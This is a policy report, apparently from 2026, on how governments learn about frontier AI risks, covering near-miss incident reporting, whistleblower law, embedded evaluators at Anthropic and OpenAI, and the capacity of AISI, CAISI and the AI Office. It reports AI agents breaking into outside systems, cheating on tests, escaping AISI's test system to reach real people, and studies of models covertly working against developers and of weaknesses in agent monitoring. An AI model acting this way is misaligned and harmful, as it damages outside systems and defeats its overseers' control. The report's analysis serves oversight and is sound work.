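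OpenAI's earlier incidents might also have served as a warning. The Medicare breach came about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A rule requiring companies to report near misses could have brought in officials in June if OpenAI's staff saw the signs and ignored them, but if everyone missed them, OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

Opponents can object that such a rule would flood regulators with reports. AI models misbehave in small ways all the time, for example by cheating on tests. If developers had to send a separate report for every shortcut or disobeyed instruction, officials could overlook a serious incident. Companies might prefer to over-report, since a serious incident attracts less attention among thousands of trivial ones.

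The objection is sound against a vague rule but much weaker against a narrow one. A rule requiring developers to report whenever a model entered, or tried to enter, an outside computer system without permission would cover seven of the nine rows in the table, all but the murder tip and the use of public US government data. If the rule required a successful break-in, it would cover five. None of the nine is known to have injured anyone, so SB 53 would cover only those that met its test for deception.

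The number of reports also looks manageable. If six large developers each had 80 cases a year as serious as whatever OpenAI was counting, officials would receive about nine reports a week. NASA's system handles roughly 100,000 reports a year by having trained analysts sort them first. Developers could report minor misbehaviour as quarterly totals, which would still show whether a problem was growing. The EU's Code already mentions near misses, but only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident.

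A near-miss rule could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because what they report may be used against them. OpenAI told the California attorney general's office how often it had lost control of its agents, and that number is now in the state's complaint against the company. Bonta can reply that OpenAI is being sued partly for withholding information, but other developers' lawyers will probably still advise them to volunteer less.

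Aviation reduces this problem by keeping the agency that reads the reports separate from the one that punishes. California partly does the same. Incident reports go to Cal OES and only the attorney general can sue, but Cal OES may pass the reports on to other state agencies. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive the reports directly, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. A near-miss law could include a safe harbour of the kind Kolt and colleagues proposed. The state could not use a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company that filed it, but could still sue over the event using evidence from elsewhere. As in aviation, the protection should not extend to serious harm, or a company could escape responsibility for an attack by being the first to report it.

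## Can insiders and outside assessors fill the gaps?

Most of what governments learn about frontier AI passes through a developer's management, which writes the safety reports, chooses the model that testers receive and files the incident reports. An employee can go straight to the authorities. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's, can read internal records and reach independent conclusions. How much governments learn from either depends on whom the law protects and what the assessor's contract allows.

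### Whom California protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for disclosing information, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can therefore report a danger even if the developer has broken no law, but only if the danger is severe enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53.

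The protection applies to disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not apply to disclosures to journalists, foreign regulators or private evaluators.

Large developers must also have an internal process for anonymous reports. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates. It must also show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

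Suppose a product engineer finds the March logs in the January-to-May example. Managing catastrophic risk is not part of the engineer's job, so SB 53 probably offers no protection, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. The engineer could safely report that the company had broken a promise in its published framework, but would have much weaker protection for reporting only that the model seemed dangerous.

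SB 53 also leaves out contractors, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Contractors may see problems first. For example, those using the platforms where Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were missing might have noticed the models answering questions they should have refused. New York's general labour law protects AI workers better than California's SB 53 does in some respects. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it applies to substantial dangers to public health or safety even when no law has been broken.

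### Europe, Britain, China and the bill in Congress

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects insiders who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may go to the authorities without telling their employer first, and no contract can waive their protection. They may also go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

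The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025, nine months before that protection began. Insiders can stay anonymous while they send an encrypted report in any official EU language and answer officials' questions through the tool.

The directive covers only breaches of law, so a danger that breaks no law falls outside it. This matters less than it might seem for frontier models, because ignoring a warning in the logs could itself breach the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Geography is probably the bigger obstacle, since many of the engineers who build the leading American models work in California, and a European court could do little about a dismissal there.

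| | Who is protected | Danger that breaks no law | Where they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most severe risks | Covered if catastrophic | State attorney general, federal authorities, or inside the company |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants | Not covered | AI Office, national authorities or inside the company; the public in some cases |
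| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including agency staff | Covered if it endangers anyone's health or safety | Employer or listed regulators; others under stricter tests |
| China | No specific protection for AI insiders | No specific rule | CAC and other departments |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Covered if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, Congress or inside the company |

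British whistleblowing law covers a wide range of dangers but gives AI workers no obvious official to tell. AISI does not appear to be on the government's list of bodies that can receive whistleblowers' reports, so a worker who went to AISI would face roughly the same stricter tests as one who went to a newspaper. Those tests are easier to meet for exceptionally serious matters.

China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential. The 2023 rules on generative AI also invite users to complain to the authorities. Neither specifically protects an AI engineer from dismissal.

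Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would close most of the gaps in California's law and protect people who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It appears not to have passed either chamber.

### What insiders have revealed

The best-known disclosure by AI insiders was about limits on what they could say. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements could stop employees from taking concerns to federal authorities. The complaint told the regulator about the agreements but not about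 the models.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to create anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They cited severe risks, including loss of control, but did not report a particular danger at either company.

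That September, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, told a Senate subcommittee that there were long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is the clearest public case of an AI insider telling a government about a severe risk that the company had not announced. His testimony came about seven months after he left OpenAI, so it was not an early warning.

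Another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had sent the board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, and that the company later gave the memo as a major reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta employee, told senators that Meta had helped China's AI efforts, which Meta disputed. Her testimony raised national security questions but did not describe a model that might cause a catastrophe.

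In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside assessor that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

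OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot judge that account without seeing what the three shared. Even if all of it concerned catastrophic risk, SB 53's own protections would not have covered a disclosure to METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI.

The firings may discourage other employees from raising concerns, whether or not they were justified. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the three as writing that the company's communications about the case had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". In January, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) had called OpenAI's expanded whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, but employees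 will probably pay more attention to what happened to their three colleagues than to the policy.

No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53 to warn California of a severe risk. A successful confidential report would leave little public trace, so the attorney general's first anonymised summary, due from January 2027, will be better evidence than the current lack of known cases.

### Assessors inside the companies

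In September 2026 the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access on the grounds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and evaluators cannot check these procedures by testing the model alone.

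Shorter visits had already produced results. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR's *Updates* reported similar findings from OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

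OpenAI split the work among four organisations in November. The initial assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Redactions, and OpenAI's confirmation of what staff say |
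| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | Redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

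Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on each request for more access, and can redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request publication delays under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

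Critics say this falls well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

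### Back through management

Some of OpenAI's terms require information to go back through the management it was supposed to bypass. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but an employee who wants to warn Apollo that nobody reads certain logs may have to let OpenAI know about the conversation first.

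The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious drawback. Transluce will examine at least one such model. The complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public and most officials will learn only about the released models. If Transluce found in April that the model in the January-to-May example tended to break into other systems, it could not publish that result while the model remained internal.

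Redaction has already kept evidence from a legislature. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which included about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

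On 27 November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied a week later that Anthropic could not provide the full report or the omitted information, again citing commercial sensitivity. That is a much weaker reason for withholding information from a few officials reading in confidence than for not publishing it. Although the exchange does not show whether Anthropic had given the evidence to AISI, it shows that an assessor can hold important evidence about a severe risk that the company refuses to give to a legislature.

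### How far the bank-examiner comparison holds

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large American banks. Their working arrangements are quite similar, since both groups spend months on site and read internal records, but METR lacks the examiners' authority. Bank examiners work for the government, enter under a statute, and can demand the bank's records. They report to an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot redact their findings or end the visit. METR entered Anthropic because the company invited it, and no law requires Anthropic to let it stay.

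Government examiners can fail too. In 2012, about 65 federal examiners were working on site at JPMorgan Chase when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to the regulator, and that the regulator had not followed up on repeated breaches of risk limits. Anthropic is a much smaller company, but its search for break-ins covered 481 million transcripts, and six people can read very few of those themselves.

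The most important difference is whom the assessors must tell. In the September pledge, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave assessors the job of reporting incidents but did not say to whom (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Transluce's published terms let it take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but do not mention a government. No publicly known term at either company requires assessors to tell officials anything. The White House accord has the same gap, and Illinois's audit law partly closes it.

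Assessors who chose to inform officials would have little legal protection. They are not the developer's employees, so SB 53's whistleblower protections do not apply to them. Federal trade secrets law protects anyone who confidentially tells an official a secret solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not someone reporting a danger that breaks no law. An assessor could send Cal OES an incident report as a member of the public, but might then face a claim for breach of contract.

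Legislators could change this without making assessors government employees. American securities law already places a duty of this kind on auditors, whom companies choose and pay. If an auditor tells a company's board of a serious illegal act that management has failed to correct, the company must notify the securities regulator within one business day. If it does not, the auditor must send its own report. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover severe dangers as well as illegal acts, and override the confidentiality clauses in assessors' contracts.

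### How independent are the assessors?

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that if METR were held to the rules for financial auditors, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight".

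Money is less of a problem. METR is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic did not pay it for the November assessment but gave it free use of its models. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire is a harder case. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

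Evaluators also face a subtler pressure to protect their access. An evaluator that offends a developer may be refused access next time, and its standing and much of its research depend on that access. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's arguments but has so far accepted their conclusions, so nobody has yet seen what happens when it tells a developer that the risk is high.

Even independent evaluators lack agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra therefore prefers publishing evidence to trusting an evaluator's private judgment. When evidence is too sensitive to publish, officials could read it with the assessors and ask how they reached their conclusions.

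Assessors already talk to governments. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, and METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. These contacts give officials expertise and a general picture of the industry, but no right to what METR learned inside a particular company. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that it limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. A developer probably would not admit METR on any other terms, so officials who want those details will need a legal right to them.

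## Can governments protect and use what they learn?

A legal right to a developer's records helps only if officials can understand the records, keep them secure and act on them. After Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting. Yet CISA, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

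### Staff first or information first

Some people conclude that governments should build expertise before they ask for much more information. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that rebuilding this capacity must start now. IFP complains that the few briefings policymakers receive tend to be "high-level and sanitized" because the government has too few experts to answer harder questions.

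Others expect governments to build capacity once they start receiving information, and the Carnegie report expresses a similar hope for SB 53. Chinese officials, for example, learned about algorithms partly by running their registry.

Whether a government needs expert staff before it seeks information seems to depend on whether access is voluntary. AISI needed skilled testers first, because their help was what it had to offer companies. The European Commission could start with few staff because the law obliges developers to answer its questions. But collecting files before anyone can read them is risky, because thieves can steal unread files too. An understaffed office would do better to ask first for the records it can read and protect, and to widen its requests as it hires.

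### Staff, money and skill

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the strongest technical team of the four bodies in the table below. It has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the government department that runs it. Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests. AISI says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

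CAISI has much less money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) put its funding at $11 million and reported the administration's request for $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. IFP counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a minimal programme and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. IFP puts the full cost of a specialist at about $350,000 a year, so $11 million would pay for about 31 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

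| Body | Staff | Yearly funding | Whom it can warn | Main powers available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million | The prime minister's office | No AI-specific power to delay a release |
| CAISI | Funding for about 30 specialists at IFP's rates | $11 million | The Commerce Department and the White House | Export controls on foreigners' access |
| AI Office | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety | Part of the Commission's budget | The European Commission, to which it belongs | Fines, and blocking or recalling a model |
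| Cal OES | No known figure for its AI work | No known figure for its AI work | The governor, the attorney general and other agencies | A lawsuit by the attorney general |

METR's November assessment of Anthropic covered one question and took about 27 person-weeks of work. An agency that did such an assessment twice a year for each of six developers would need about seven full-time people for that question alone. The AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit could cover about five such questions if it did nothing else.

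CAISI has also lost leaders. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor left after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that the successor resigned. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had ousted both men. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director, and NIST had lost more than 700 positions by early 2026 (CyberScoop, 2026). CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

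### Who can act on a warning

Suppose that in the January-to-May example, government testers find in April that the model breaks into outside networks. In Britain, their warning could reach the prime minister quickly. A job advertisement, AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, mentions "direct lines to No. 10", and Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The prime minister could press the developer to wait and tell banks and hospitals to prepare, but there is no AI law the prime minister could use to delay the release.

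CAISI could alert the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. The department used that power for its June 2026 order on foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the department acted before the government could have introduced its new classified tests. The center says this made the administration's response to what it learned even harder to predict. That unpredictability could make developers more reluctant to volunteer bad news.

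The AI Office has the shortest route from learning about a model to acting on it, because it is part of the Commission, which can block a release in Europe. But it would first have to run its own test.

Cal OES does not test models. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. SB 53 gives no state official the power to stop a release. The attorney general could ask a court to intervene under other laws, as the state has done since the Hugging Face attack, but a court would be unlikely to rule between April and May.

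### Why governments keep the files secret

A document that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards, or how a company guards its weights, would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies, and it is not always safe on government computers. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments and site security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken the files, but warned the companies that the intruders might have seen them.

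That danger is a good reason for public-records exemptions like those in California and Illinois. US federal law already exempts classified documents and confidential business information from public-records requests. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act protects trade secrets. It also requires officials to request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces what a thief can take, but it could prevent officials from checking an old risk report against a later incident. They could keep the developer's conclusions and delete the technical details.

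A testing agency has to control the models it receives as well as its documents. In July, agents reached real people from AISI's test system. AISI (2026) says it has since worked extensively on the security and monitoring of its tests. It also published a report on the incident, which developers can use to judge whether to trust AISI with another model.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders have much less evidence about CAISI. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo, which said CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. The ban was not total, since CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI in July.

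Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official to ask about the ban (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna asked why CAISI had also removed documents about its testing agreements. If CAISI finds a dangerous ability and nobody acts, the public will probably not learn about the ability or the failure to act.

The unpublished US testing framework raises the same problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmarks but none "to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a public-records request for the framework, argues that the agencies carrying it out cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right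 to keep some communications confidential. Secrecy may also reduce what the government learns. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that companies left out of the briefings will not volunteer for reviews they know too little about.

Chilson's distinction is useful. An agency could publish how many models it tested, how long it had each one, whether the developer removed the safeguards, and how often a warning led to a change. None of this would help an attacker. Legislators could read the dangerous details in private, as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already does with the work of the spy agencies.

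### Britain waits for Washington

AISI's access to new American models narrowed in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. The company said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

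On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says the request covered the models released that week. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, says the request came from Cairncross's office and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

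A senior US official gave Politico two reasons: the companies were American, and the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The second is serious when a model is good at finding software flaws, because each additional organisation with access is another place it could leak from. But British hospitals and banks often run the same software as American ones, so a delay that gives American defenders a head start leaves British systems exposed for longer.

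On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relied on the Telegraph for this and had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the companies. The request and the reversal were reported 17 days apart, but AISI began losing access earlier, with Mythos 5.1.

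Once the other models were on sale, AISI could presumably have tested them as a customer, without the extra help its agreements provide. A British law requiring access would have strengthened AISI's position but would not have guaranteed access. The White House only made a request in September, but the Commerce Department had used export controls in June. If the department used them again, an American company could not obey both governments, and it would probably obey the American one because that government can prosecute its executives.

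The United States also loses when AISI cannot test. AISI has several times CAISI's budget, and when it tested GPT-6 Astra, it found behaviour that OpenAI's own test had missed. An administration that wants to secure American systems has good reason to want AISI's findings early.

### What other countries can see

Countries without frontier developers depend even more on decisions made abroad. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September 2026 after a three-month delay. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* reports that Anthropic and the US government had restricted the model.

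This delay exposes a weakness in the EU's legal powers, which mainly concern models on the European market. A developer that considers a model too dangerous for general release may offer it only to selected American organisations. The Commission could then have its weakest claim to information about the models that worry it most, even though a stolen model or an escaped agent could still cause harm in Europe.

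Smaller countries can read published reports and test open-weight models, which show roughly, and after a delay, what closed models could already do. Governments can also pool their expertise through the international network of AI safety institutes, which ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, Britain, the EU and the United States, launched in November 2024. Membership does not give them a right to see a company's model.

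Faster warnings, which Australia lacked after the Medicare breach, would help these countries more than copies of the models. A government that hosts a developer could agree to tell another state within days of learning that a model has attacked that state's systems. It could do so without revealing anything about how the model works.

### Who controls the testers

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials were asked in the autumn of 2026 to have CAISI report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, some critics worry that the executive branch could politicise decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Others say that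 working more closely with the president's staff could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

AISI's experience partly supports the reply, since AISI is close to the prime minister's office and well funded. But AISI also publishes findings that embarrass developers and AISI itself. CAISI would be closer to political power, and there would be little public record for checking what the White House said about its results. The arrangement will matter more if reporting increases. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

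Officials with early access may also gain influence over who else can use a model. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the partners that get their most capable cyber models first. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that a White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. That denial is hard to reconcile with the June order, which Anthropic had to obey. Chilson was probably thinking of this kind of power when he asked what could go wrong with "a secret process" for early access.

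A bill from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise funding for it. The House science committee advanced the bill on 25 June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish. Congress could also protect CAISI's findings by giving the director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to send each evaluation to the relevant committees, in secret where necessary, before the White House can edit it.
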